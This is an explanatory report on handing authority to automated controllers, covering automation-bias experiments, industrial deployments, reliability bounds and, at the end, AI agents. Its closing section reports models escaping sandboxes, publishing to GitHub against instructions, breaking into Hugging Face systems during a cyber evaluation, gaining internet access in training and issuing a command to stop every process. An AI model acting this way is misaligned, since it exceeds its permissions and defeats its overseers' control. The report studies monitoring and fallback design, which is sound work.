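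For this reason Bainbridge wants automatic systems to "fail obviously" rather than degrade gracefully. NIST does recommend graceful degradation, but by this it means a planned descent through modes with increasing operator involvement. A plant can follow both recommendations if it announces every change of mode.

### Students who approved a wrong diagnosis

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) tested some of these claims on 56 engineering students in Berlin. The students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, which ran by itself until a valve or sensor failed. They then had to find the cause, order the right repair and keep the oxygen and pressure in range by hand during the one-minute repair. They also had two small side tasks.

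Fourteen students worked without help throughout. The others had one of three aids during the middle three of five 40-minute blocks, and everyone worked by hand in the first and last. Before the experiment, the researchers told the students with an aid that it was reliable but not perfect, and that they should check its diagnoses. Each reading stayed hidden until a student clicked on it, so the software could record which readings each student had looked at. The aid was right 18 times in a row and then gave a wrong diagnosis.

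| Aid | Closest level of authority | Time to the correct repair order | Time oxygen was out of range | Followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | Alarm with an explanation | 28.3 s | 143 s | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and recommended actions | Advisory mode | 28.5 s | 138 s | 7 of 14 |
| Carries out everything once the student confirms | Operator-approved mode | 20.9 s | 103 s | 5 of 14 |

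The aids helped when they were right, and the one that acted on confirmation helped most. For the fault that the aids misdiagnosed, 13 of the 14 students without an aid found the true cause. The groups were too small to rank the aids by how often students followed the wrong diagnosis.

Of the 18 students who followed the aid when it was wrong, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see the error. The students who caught the error spent longer on each reading when it contradicted the aid, while those who missed it spent no longer than usual. In a second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation at this point and asked the students what they had seen. Four of the five students who had followed the aid after a complete check could not report the readings correctly. Three said that a gas flow was normal when it was far below normal.

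In the last block, when the aids were gone, the students who had carried out the actions themselves kept the oxygen in range better than in the first block, while those whose aid had acted for them did slightly worse. The difference was statistically significant once the researchers pooled the other two groups, but they describe the evidence as weak. Diagnosis did not suffer in any group. The students had been learning the task for only a few hours, so the result is more about failing to gain skill than losing it.

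Other experiments have mostly found the same pattern. *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) describes an experiment in which people used an expert system for a navigation task until it was made to fail. People who had a poor grasp of the situation took longer to decide, which the researchers attribute to passively receiving an answer instead of actively working out the problem. According to Manzey and colleagues, the loss was greatest with a system that acted once the person agreed. They also summarise *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which found problems mainly after people had used aids that carried out the actions.

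In contrast, one study by Lorenz and colleagues, using almost the same life-support task, found that people coped better after a complete failure if they had used an aid that acted by itself unless they vetoed it. These people had also spent more time checking the aid's diagnoses. But the veto came with a fixed waiting time, and Manzey and colleagues think this and strong practice effects make the result hard to interpret.

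### Training people on the aid's mistakes

The second experiment also tested early exposure to a failure as a remedy. All 88 students used the aid that acts on confirmation, and half of them saw it give a wrong diagnosis at the start. When it gave a wrong diagnosis later, 2 of those 44 students followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen it fail before. If the early failure had no effect, a gap this large would arise about 5 percent of the time by an exact test, so the result needs repeating.

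The students' trust fell sharply after the early failure and recovered slowly as correct diagnoses followed, but they kept checking. They opened 97 percent of the necessary readings throughout, compared with 92 percent in the other group. In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Onnasch and Wickens (2013) attribute over-reliance to long periods in which the automation works properly. The Berlin experiment found no such effect, but it compared only 5 correct diagnoses with 20, and a plant's controller makes 20 decisions in a few hours.

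Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, found that this training helps only with the kind of failure people have practiced. For half of their 23 students, the aid missed two of ten faults during training, while the rest were only told that it might fail. When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 80 percent of the students who had only been warned overlooked the fault until the system reached a critical state, against 18 percent of those who had seen misses in training. By the second miss the groups were about equal, because everyone had now seen one. At the end, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74 percent of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Conversely, in an earlier study by the same researchers, wrong diagnoses in training made people check diagnoses but did not make them watch the system while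 the aid was silent.

Plant drills therefore need to cover different ways the controller can fail. Unplugging a network cable teaches operators to recognize a controller that has stopped, but not to doubt one that is still running and writing a plausible setpoint based on a faulty thermometer.

Manzey's review with Parasuraman, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, is more pessimistic. It concludes that experts and beginners both tend to follow faulty aids, and that training or instructions cannot prevent this. The experiments fit a milder conclusion, that exposure to failures reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them, and that warnings alone do little.

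### Two weeks without a start-up

Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, measured how fast people forget a procedure. They taught engineering students in Bochum to start up a simulated waste-water plant in 13 steps within three or four minutes. One version followed a fixed order, another branched depending on a temperature, and a third required students to carry out two sequences at once. Each version had its own study with 80 students, and the analysis includes 226 of the 240.

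Training took two hours. A week later, three of the four groups in each study had a refresher of about 30 minutes. The *practice* group ran four start-ups with the manual, the *test* group ran one without it, and the *rehearsal* group did written exercises on a computer, such as putting the steps in order. Another week later, everyone tried the start-up again without help.

| Procedure | Litres produced after training, no-refresher group | Two weeks later, no refresher | Practice | Test | Written exercises |
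|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 337 | 83 | 207 | 135 | 113 |
| Branching | 396 | 19 | 106 | 160 | 1 |
| Two sequences at once | 490 | 44 | 294 | 159 | 157 |

Without a refresher, output fell by 75 to 95 percent in two weeks. The measurement exaggerates the fall because the figure after training is each student's best of four attempts, while the later one is a single first attempt. The later figure would probably have been lower even if nobody had forgotten anything. The researchers also left out students who did badly in training. The comparison between groups doesn't have this flaw, because all four groups took the same final test.

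Across the three studies, the practice group made fewer mistakes than the test group. Frank and Kluge still think a test may be the most worthwhile refresher because it takes less time, but they describe both sessions as lasting about 30 minutes. The written exercises were nearly useless for the branching procedure. Their earlier *Counteracting skill decay* (2014) reported something similar, with exercises that involved no hands-on work preserving people's knowledge of a start-up while their skill declined moderately. An operator can therefore pass a written exam on the fallback procedure and still be unable to carry it out in time.

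### From students to a control room

The students were beginners with only hours of training, far less than an operator with 15 years on a column. Frank and Kluge expect job experience to reduce skill loss but not prevent it. Real skill loss also develops over months or years, and Manzey and colleagues suspect that their experiment, which lasted a few hours, underestimates it. The students' inexperience could make the experiments overstate the loss in real plants, and the short duration could make them understate it, so the percentages don't transfer. The order of the results, such as hands-on practice working better than written exercises, probably does.

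The experiments apply best to new operators. Bainbridge worried that plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Someone who started work on the butadiene column after January 2022 may never have set its valves by hand for a whole shift.

Over-trust may not be limited to beginners. Manzey and colleagues describe a simulator study by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots had to deal with ice on the wings or tail. A decision aid improved the pilots' decisions when its advice was correct, but wrong advice led to worse decisions than no advice, even though the pilots could feel movements that contradicted it. The harm was greater when the aid recommended an action than when it only described the icing.

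Field evidence from process plants is thinner. Forbes and colleagues describe both distrust and over-reliance among operators who work under MPC. Bainbridge knew of a plant where the operators kept in practice by putting the process in manual at night unless managers were present.

Vogel, Conein and colleagues (2025), in *What should I do now?*, ran refreshers in the chemical industry. Twenty-four trainee technicians practised emergencies in virtual reality and made fewer errors and responded faster. A second study trained 45 people in teamwork during normal work. The researchers note that the chemical industry has no standard for refresher training comparable to those in aviation and shipping. Their trainees were closer to real operators than the students were, but were still at the start of their careers.

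### Practice at each level of authority

In shadow mode, operators run the plant as before and lose nothing. Advisory mode keeps them in practice at making moves, because they still enter each one, but it adds the work of reading and judging advice. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which people performed worse with computer help because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. She also thinks that following advice gives no practice in working out what to do. The Berlin students did keep their diagnostic skill, though only over a few hours.

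In operator-approved mode, operators no longer enter and time moves themselves, which is the skill the Berlin students failed to improve when the aid did it for them. They still have to judge each move, but repetition makes them less careful. If a controller acted every five minutes, as BCOOLER does, and needed approval each time, a 12-hour shift would bring 144 requests. Checking each for two minutes would take 4.8 hours, while ten seconds each would take 24 minutes, and an operator with other work will drift towards ten seconds.

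If one request in 1,000 is harmful, an operator meets one about every seven shifts. The value of approval depends on the share $c$ that the operator catches:

$$\text{harmful moves that reach the plant} = (1-c) \times \text{harmful moves proposed}$$

In operator-approved mode, 9 of 14 students caught the wrong diagnosis, so $c$ is 0.64 and approval cuts harmful moves by a factor of less than three. Among students who had seen an earlier failure, 42 of 44 caught the wrong diagnosis, which raises the factor to 22. Even the lower figure may overestimate how well approval would work in a control room, because an alarm had already told the students that something was wrong.

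An approval rate of 99.9 percent could result from a good controller or from operators who click without looking. The time operators spend on each request can help show which. If they spend as long on a request that contradicts the readings as on a routine one, they are behaving like the students who looked without noticing. A falling average time is harder to interpret, since the Berlin students also learned to skip readings they didn't need.

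A plant can measure $c$ directly by inserting harmful requests that the software will block even if the operator accepts them. If operators catch 18 out of 20, the true share they catch is probably between about 68 and 99 percent. Bainbridge advises against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators will stop trusting it. Running the test on a simulator, with the operators' knowledge, avoids most of that problem, but operators who expect test requests will check more carefully than usual.

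Approval also works badly if managers treat every refusal as a defect. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which builds on Bainbridge, argues that the variability of human work is an asset that engineers tend to treat as a liability. The approval step exists so that an operator can refuse a request when, for example, a pump sounds wrong.

Under closed-loop control, operators no longer get practice at making judgments or moving the controls. Stepping in therefore demands more of them than at the earlier levels, which kept those skills in practice, and the demand grows as the controller improves. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

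### Keeping operators able to take over

**Scheduled manual periods.** Bainbridge suggests a short period of hands-on control in every shift. With 12-hour shifts, an hour per shift would lose about 8 percent of the controller's savings. If four crews each do one hour a week, the loss is 4 hours out of 168, or 2.4 percent. No experiment above shows how often experienced operators need to practice, so a plant would have to start with frequent periods and lengthen the gaps while watching how smoothly operators take over. If operators choose the hours, they will choose calm ones. Assigning the hours at random, except during upsets, gives broader practice and also provides the comparison with manual control that the butadiene column lacked. BCOOLER's alternate days would have provided neither, because the old rules ran the chillers when BCOOLER was off.

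**Simulator refreshers.** Operators can't practice handling a runaway reactor or a start-up during manual hours, so they need a simulator. Bainbridge thinks a very simple simulator can teach a plant's basic behavior, but training operators to react quickly requires an accurate one. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she would train general strategies for solving problems. A plant that trained its controller on a simulator can use the same one for operators at little extra cost. But the operators then learn from the same model as the controller. If the model omits a delay, neither will have learned to handle it, so some sessions should replay real upsets from the plant's records.

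**Displays of the next moves.** An MPC system can show its planned moves. For a reinforcement-learning policy, a display would have to run the policy on a simulator to show where it is heading, and would be only as accurate as the simulator. Bainbridge sets a stricter condition. If operators have to follow the computer's decisions in detail, it must decide by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if that is technically less efficient. The engineers' review at the butadiene column applied a version of this condition.

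Better displays alone won't stop operators from approving mistakes, since 11 of the Berlin students had the contradicting readings in front of them. Software could compare the forecast with what the plant then does and sound an alarm when they diverge, without relying on anyone to notice the difference.

**A cap on loops per operator.** One person can supervise many controllers while they work, but the number that matters is how many that person could run by hand after a common failure. If a job needs an adjustment of $m$ minutes every $T$ minutes, and the operator can give a share $\rho$ of the time to such work, the limit is

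$$k = \frac{\rho\,T}{m}.$$

As an invented example, suppose a job like the butadiene column needs a one-minute adjustment every 15 minutes, and half the operator's time is kept free for alarms. A practised operator could manage seven such jobs. Someone out of practice might need three minutes for each adjustment and have to make one every ten minutes, and so could manage only one job. The experiments above did not vary the number of loops. A plant can get real figures by timing its operators during the manual periods. It should use times from recent sessions, because a cap on jobs per operator based on how people worked before the controller arrived will be too high.

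## What had to be shown before each step up, compared across the cases

If a plant can still run without its learned controller, operators can give the controller more authority and later withdraw it. The evidence used to decide when to increase that authority differed greatly across the industrial projects.

| Case | Levels used, and time at each | Shown before the software acted | Limits when it first acted | Fallback | Who reported it |
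|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC in refineries | Shadow, then closed loop, within two to three weeks of commissioning | "Satisfactory" forecasts, then "reasonable" moves | A few variables, held near present values, with slow moves | Base-layer loops and operators | Vendors and practitioners |
| Coal boilers (DeepThermal) | Advisory, in tests of one to two hours | No closed loop reported | None needed | Operators decline the advice | The developers |
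| Evonik's butene column | Advisory since late 2024 | Closed loop still in development | None needed | Operators decline the advice | Evonik |
| Google's data centres | Advisory by 2016, closed loop by September 2017 | Not published | A narrower range than the controller could have used | A "neutral state", with the old rules as backup | Google and DeepMind |
| Chinese server rooms | A check of outputs, then 4 cooling units in May 2024, 6 in September, all by November | Outputs that passed inspection, then good running at each stage | 4 of 10 or 11 units | PID loops | The developers, some of them from a data-centre company |
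| Two chiller plants (BCOOLER) | Closed loop on alternate days, three months per site | Response tests of the model | 59 limits on settings, 24 on measurements | The old rules | DeepMind, Google and Trane |
| Butadiene column at ENEOS | Advisory for six months, closed loop for 35 days, then routine use | Stability on past and live data, product in specification, satisfied veteran operators | Two valves, with unpublished rule-based limits | Operators set the valves | Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials |
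| Fadhili gas plant | Closed loop in three phases, lengths unpublished | An evaluation of reliability, without criteria | One section of the unit | Not described | Yokogawa |

### Where the projects agree and where they differ

In all the published accounts, interlocks, building-system checks or a safety instrumented system protect against accidents, rather than the learned controller. A bad model can therefore waste energy or spoil product, but that protection stays in place. Every project could also go back a step, and those that moved to closed-loop control all began by limiting the controller's authority. The refineries limited the range of values it could set, the server-room projects the number of cooling units it controlled, ENEOS the equipment it controlled, and the chiller-plant projects the days on which it was in control.

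The length of the advisory period seems to depend mostly on how much work it makes for operators. It made little work at ENEOS, but BCOOLER's settings came to 3,456 values a day, too many for operators to enter by hand.

Controllers were trained in simulators where mistakes could do more damage. Yokogawa used one because bad control actions on a distillation column spoil product. BCOOLER's team had no accurate simulator and trained its controller on the buildings themselves. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* notes that reinforcement learning is rarely used in real-world environments, and that the examples are mainly low-risk, such as building energy management.

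The projects with the longest advisory stages also have the weakest baseline comparisons. ENEOS and Evonik compared their results with earlier operation, while the chiller plants, which had no published advisory stage, alternated days between the learned controller and the old rules. A plant needs an advisory stage to find out whether operators can accept the controller's moves, and alternating days to find out whether those moves save anything.

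The projects also differ in who decides whether a controller gets more authority. In the server rooms, the data centre's operator decided. At ENEOS, the two companies agreed on a 30-day target beforehand. In refineries, the decision rests mostly with the engineers who built the controller. None of the accounts describes an outside assessor with a veto, so most of the people who judged the evidence also wanted the project to succeed.

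### What a clean record rules out

Suppose operators have to take over from a controller at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ times an hour, and each takeover is independent of the others. The chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is

$$P(0) = e^{-\lambda T}.$$

The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

$$\lambda_{95} = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

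For the 840 hours at ENEOS, the bound is 3/840 an hour, or one takeover per 280 hours.

| Time without a takeover | The true rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 35 days (840 hours) | One per 280 hours, or 12 days |
| One year | One per 2,920 hours, or four months |
| Four years | One per 11,700 hours, or 16 months |
| 34 years | One per 100,000 hours, or 11 years |

The last row matters because the 2003 safety standard does not let a plant assume that its ordinary control system fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours. Even that rate is too low to demonstrate by running one controller.

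The true rate may be far lower than these upper bounds. But a mediocre controller can easily pass a short test. A controller that needs a takeover every 1,000 hours on average, or about every six weeks, has a 49 percent chance of running for 30 days without a takeover.

The calculation assumes that every manual takeover was counted and reported. Sakura, the ENEOS Materials manager, reports none in the 35 days, but Yokogawa wrote in its 2022 release that "basically, no human intervention was required", which could mean there was a little. A single takeover would have raised the bound to one per 177 hours.

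The four-year row is hypothetical for ENEOS. It applies only to one controller under one set of limits, but the companies have changed the model at least once. They have also not published a count of takeovers for the whole period.

The constant rate is the assumption most likely to be wrong. Suppose the cooling water fails once in five years on average, and the controller always handles it badly. The chance that no such failure happens during a trial is 98 percent over 35 days and 45 percent over four years. The controller could therefore have a clean four-year record simply because the cooling water never failed.

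Counting the upsets a controller has handled, as well as its hours of operation, shows how little evidence there is about rare upsets. If the controller has handled three cooling-water failures without trouble, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its chance of failing in the next one is still 63 percent. After ten, the bound is 26 percent. Few plants will ever have ten, so most of the evidence about rare upsets has to come from a simulator, and the operating envelope should exclude upsets that engineers can't simulate well.

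Dependence between the tests also weakens the evidence. Thirty-five winter days with similar feed are closer to one long test than to 840 separate ones. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) calculates how confident a sceptic may be who doubts that the tests are independent. At first the sceptic's confidence rises almost as fast as that of someone who assumes independence. Then it grows more slowly, peaks, and eventually falls towards zero, even though no test has failed. One possible explanation is that a very long run of successes can also mean that the tests keep repeating the same easy case.

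### Earning authority for one period at a time

Aviation has a similar problem, because test flights are few compared with the flights that follow. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) gives figures of roughly 1,000 test flights before certification and 100 million to a billion flights over the lifetime. Its answer is that the tests only have to support the first six months with a small fleet, and experience from those six months then helps to support the next six with a larger one. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), Bishop and colleagues have developed this into a formal method for self-driving vehicles, called confidence bootstrapping, in which the size of each deployment depends on a conservative bound for a limited time ahead.

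A simple version works for a plant. If engineers begin with no idea of the takeover rate and treat all rates as equally likely, then after $T_1$ clean hours the chance that the next $T_2$ are also clean is

$$\frac{T_1}{T_1+T_2}.$$

After 840 clean hours, the next 84 have a 91 percent chance of being clean, the next 840 have 50 percent, and the next year has 9 percent. The formula is pessimistic because it leaves out the simulator tests and six months of advisory operation. The aviation argument includes such evidence as a prior probability that the software has no faults. That probability is harder to defend for a neural network, because engineers can't inspect it line by line.

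The formula also assumes that the next period resembles the last, which stops being true when a plant widens a limit. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much a self-driving vehicle's old record is worth in new conditions. In its example, 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old conditions count for only about 120 in the new ones, even though the new conditions are milder, with 9 percent of scenarios being difficult instead of 14. If that ratio held for a heater, 2,000 good hours at ±5 °C would count for about 240 at ±10 °C. The true figure is probably lower, because a wider clamp makes the job harder.

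An improving reliability trend isn't enough evidence either. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that some software updates reduce reliability even while the general trend is upward, and a forecast based on the trend won't reflect the drop until the next failure. This is a particular problem for a controller that retrains often.

### A test that can approve, reject or abstain

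*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) uses a formal test, run entirely in simulation, to decide whether to deploy a trained reinforcement-learning policy. The test has three possible outcomes: deploy the policy, reject it, or abstain, which leaves a conventional controller in charge.

The plant first writes a "contract". It sets out the mix of conditions that the policy must handle, the highest acceptable chance of failure (5 percent by default), a bound on wrongful approvals (10 percent) and the fallback controller. In the experiments, 70 percent of the mix was normal running and 30 percent was stress, such as sensor noise, delays and drift. Each simulated run gets a score

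$$f = 1 - \left(0.5\,v + 0.3\,c + 0.2\,\frac{t}{H}\right)$$

where $v$ is the rate of limit violations, $c$ measures how bad the worst 5 percent of outcomes are, $t$ is the time the process takes to recover, and $H$ is the length of the run. A score below 0.8 is a failure. If $v$ is 0.1, $c$ is 0.3 and recovery takes a tenth of the run, the score is 0.84, so the run passes although the policy broke a limit about a tenth of the time.

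The software then works through three stages:

1. It searches for the conditions under which the policy starts to fail. A statistical model predicts the score, and the next simulation goes where the prediction is close to 0.8, where it is uncertain, and where the contract makes the conditions likely. This took about 152 runs per policy, against 185 to 320 for the other search methods.
2. A neural network turns the results into an estimated risk $\hat p$. The researchers compare such estimates with the simulated failure rates of 500 other policies, and derive a safety margin $q$ large enough to cover the network's underestimates for about 90 percent of them.
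3. The policy is approved if $\hat p + q$ is at most 5 percent, and rejected if $\hat p$ alone is above 5 percent. Otherwise the software abstains.

With a margin of 1 percentage point, the test approves a policy with an estimated risk of 3 percent, abstains at 4.5 percent and rejects at 8 percent. If the network badly underestimates the risk of more than about a tenth of the 500 policies, the margin exceeds 5 points and the test can't approve any policy.

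Jang and colleagues tried this on a private simulator of a paper machine and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a public simulation of a chemical plant that researchers have used for decades. On average, 4.4 percent of the approved policies were unsafe, compared with 8.6 percent for the best competing method, and the test was conclusive for 88.6 percent of policies. When the test could not abstain, the share of approved policies that were unsafe rose to 16.4 percent.

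The guarantee is that at most 10 percent of all the policies tested will be both approved and unsafe, so the share of approved policies that are unsafe can be higher. If a plant tests 100 policies and approves 40, ten of those 40, or a quarter, could be unsafe within the bound. A policy counts as safe if it fails in no more than 5 percent of runs. A run on the paper machine lasts eight hours, so a policy at that limit would fail about once a week under the contract's conditions.

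The guarantee also requires the candidate to be a typical member of the same group as the 500 calibration policies. The researchers made that group by training with 18 combinations of settings and 28 random starting points. A plant would normally pick the policy that looked best, and Jang and colleagues list such selection among the things that break the guarantee.

The guarantees depend on the contract and the simulator matching the plant. When real conditions differed from the contract by 10 percent, wrongful approvals rose to 7.2 percent. At a 30 percent difference they reached 19.4 percent, or 9.2 percent with continued recalibration. The researchers describe the guarantees as relative to the simulator and also recommend a shadow-mode stage.

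Conventional controllers did poorly on the same test, with 22.3 percent for PID, 18.7 percent for MPC, and 11.2 percent for a cautious form of MPC. The fallback is a stricter version of that cautious MPC, so abstaining is not automatically safer. However, the conventional controller has usually run the real plant for years, and no simulated score can replace that experience. The contract is probably the most useful part of DEPLOY-RL for a plant to borrow, because it requires engineers to state in advance which conditions count, what a failure is, and how many failures they will accept.

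### What government guidance asks for

In December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies in seven countries published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. The guidance starts a step earlier than most of the industrial accounts, with the question of whether an established method would do the job. ENEOS could answer this because its attempts at conventional automation had failed.

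The agencies then recommend testing on dedicated test equipment, moving to more realistic systems that include real control hardware, and going to the live plant for further tests only after "sufficient testing" elsewhere. Several other recommendations bear on closed-loop control:

- Plants should limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.
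- Where AI does change the control logic, safety thresholds or readings from alternative sensors should trigger a human check.
- Every AI-enabled process needs a way back to conventional automation or manual control, and the emergency plans should cover how to bypass the AI.
- Contracts with suppliers should let the operator switch AI features off.
- Language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

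The guidance is voluntary and does not specify how much testing is enough. It includes a fictional business case for software that predicts generator failures. The case sets targets of 25 percent less downtime and 15 percent lower maintenance costs, but requires only that false alarms be "rare". Real projects also give precise figures for savings but vague safety criteria.

More detailed American guidance may follow. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, April 2026) outlines a planned NIST document for operators of critical infrastructure. The document is meant to cover graceful degradation and fail-safe operation, and one of its examples is a monitoring system that watches for conditions outside the region in which engineers verified it. The outline sets no thresholds yet.

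### When to step down

CISA and its partners also tell plants to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, for instance when the AI's output falls below a performance or safety standard. The industrial accounts rarely give such thresholds. BCOOLER's developers didn't publish how large a violation would end its control. At ENEOS, a member of the plant's staff told Yokogawa that they "can simply stop the AI", but didn't say what would make them do so.

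Two research systems have explicit rules. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* analyses a factory trial in which a fallback takes over when a temperature leaves its permitted range, and the learned controller resumes once the temperature returns. This protects the equipment, but the learned controller regains authority without anyone finding out why the temperature left its range.

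*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) describes a learned controller for a local power grid that hands over to a conventional optimiser before anything goes wrong. At each step, the software calculates how uncertain it is about the learned controller's proposed action, and the optimiser decides instead if the uncertainty reaches a threshold. The researchers set the threshold using test states they class as critical. With 100 such states and a permitted miss rate of 5 percent, the optimiser would take over in about 95 of them. The rule covers only dangers that resemble the test states, and it doesn't limit how often the optimiser takes over needlessly.

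Both rules work from moment to moment. A plant also needs a slower rule for when a controller should lose a whole level of authority, and this rule can be based on takeover counts. For example, a plant might grant closed-loop authority on the understanding that operators will have to take over no more than once per 1,000 hours, and demote the controller after a certain number of takeovers in any 30-day month.

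| Demote after | Chance of demoting a controller that meets the standard, per year | Chance of catching one that has slipped to a takeover every 100 hours, in its first month |
|---|---|---|
| 2 takeovers | 88% | 99% |
| 3 takeovers | 36% | 97% |
| 4 takeovers | 7% | 93% |

Four is sensible if a demotion costs the plant a month of savings. If a bad move could damage equipment, the plant might accept the false alarms that come with three.

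The count works only if operators feel free to take over. If they know a fourth takeover will end the plant's savings, some will hesitate, and managers may encourage them to. The plant can reduce that pressure by excluding scheduled manual practice from the count and having someone outside the production team review the reasons for takeovers. A single event that damaged equipment or breached a safety limit should have the same consequence as a fourth takeover.

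Other signs call for different steps down.

| What the plant finds | Where the controller goes | What has to happen before it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Too many takeovers in a month | Operator-approved mode | An explanation for each takeover, and a month with few rejected moves |
| Damage or a breached safety limit that the controller helped to cause | Shadow mode | The cause found, and a replay in which the corrected controller avoids it |
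| Feed or weather outside anything in its record | Its earlier, narrower limits | Small test moves under the new conditions |
| No saving left in a comparison of days on and off | Off, or advisory mode | A new model that shows a saving |
| No operator on the shift with recent manual practice | Advisory mode for that shift | A manual session or a simulator drill |

A plant can also set an end date for the controller's authority. If closed-loop control lapses after six months unless someone renews it, the engineers have to review the takeovers, the new conditions and the savings even when nothing has gone wrong. Renewal also records who made the decision, which few of the published accounts do.

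## General AI agents: which lessons from plants carry over

AI companies also hand over authority in steps, but to software that can do far more kinds of things than a controller on a column. An *agent* is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files, browse the web or send messages. Each action depends on the results of the one before, so an agent is in closed loop as soon as it can act. The steps differ in how many of its actions a person sees beforehand and which systems it can reach.

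### Who approves a coding agent's actions

Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, started out in a form of operator-approved mode, which users can relax themselves. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), in late 2025 and early 2026 new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and this share rose to over 40 percent by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users.

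Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to watching and stepping in. But interruptions are a rough measure of supervision. People most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction (32 percent), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent). If a plant counted takeovers this way, its total would include both safety interventions and takeovers by impatient operators.

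By the summer, many users had stopped checking individual actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of permission prompts, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. Nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking, often broad enough to allow almost anything. Since 14 August, new sessions on the individual and team plans have used *auto mode* by default. A classifier checks each action and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own systems. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. Few of the industrial accounts give such a precise threshold for falling back.

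To compare the two methods, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and once per session replaced a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6 percent) and the classifier blocked 937 (89 percent). The testers caught only 6 of the 116 that the classifier missed, so having a person check the commands it let through would have added very little. The Berlin students were much better at catching a wrong diagnosis, but an alarm had already alerted them.

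Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less at stake than developers working on their own code. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also attacked the classifier with synthetic cases. The classifier missed 12 percent of them at first and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic recommends that people review the actions themselves.

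Approval may work better for larger decisions. Users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans but 3 percent of its single commands, though they may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

Engineers or managers widen a plant controller's authority after reviewing its record, whereas each Claude Code user can widen the agent's authority from a settings menu without requiring it to meet a set standard. Anthropic also releases new models, so part of a user's experience over 750 sessions comes from models that the agent no longer uses.

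### Three pauses and a release held back

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages of access to a model: research in isolated computing environments called *sandboxes*, practical use by employees, and release to outside customers. The company requires a safety review before each step up. In 2026 it also went back a step several times.

| When | What went wrong | What OpenAI stopped | What it restored |
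|---|---|---|---|
| Before 20 July | A long-running model worked around its restrictions during internal use | Internal access to the model | Limited access, with a monitor that reviews whole sessions |
| July and August | Agents in a cybersecurity test broke into another company's systems | Research jobs that could run code or reach the internet, then two weeks of training | One job at a time, under new isolation and monitoring rules |
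| 20 September | A model in training gained limited internet access | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, for 11 days | Training without internet access |
| Autumn | GPT-6.1 Astra did not stay within the scope of its tasks | The model's release | Nothing by mid-November |

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the long-running model often kept trying when the sandbox blocked it, whereas earlier models gave up. In one case, OpenAI had told it to post its results only to an internal channel, but the public instructions for the task said to publish them on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then published the results on GitHub.

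OpenAI withdrew access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions and added a monitor that can pause a session for the user to review. It then replayed some of the earlier situations with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It gives no counts, and a replay doesn't always reproduce the model's original behavior. One of the missed actions was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop in its computing environment, which had no effect only because it timed out. Plant safety engineers would call that a near miss and rate it by what the command could have done.

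In July, agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation got past the restrictions meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. Before July, OpenAI monitored internal use and its main training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, but not every run that used tools. The new rules extend monitoring to all training and evaluation with tools for its stronger models. OpenAI aims for an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. If staff can't rule out a serious violation within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the job. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it covers.

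The September pause came after a model in training exploited a network configuration error. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the pause lasted 11 days. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* adds that a monitoring model had detected the incident.

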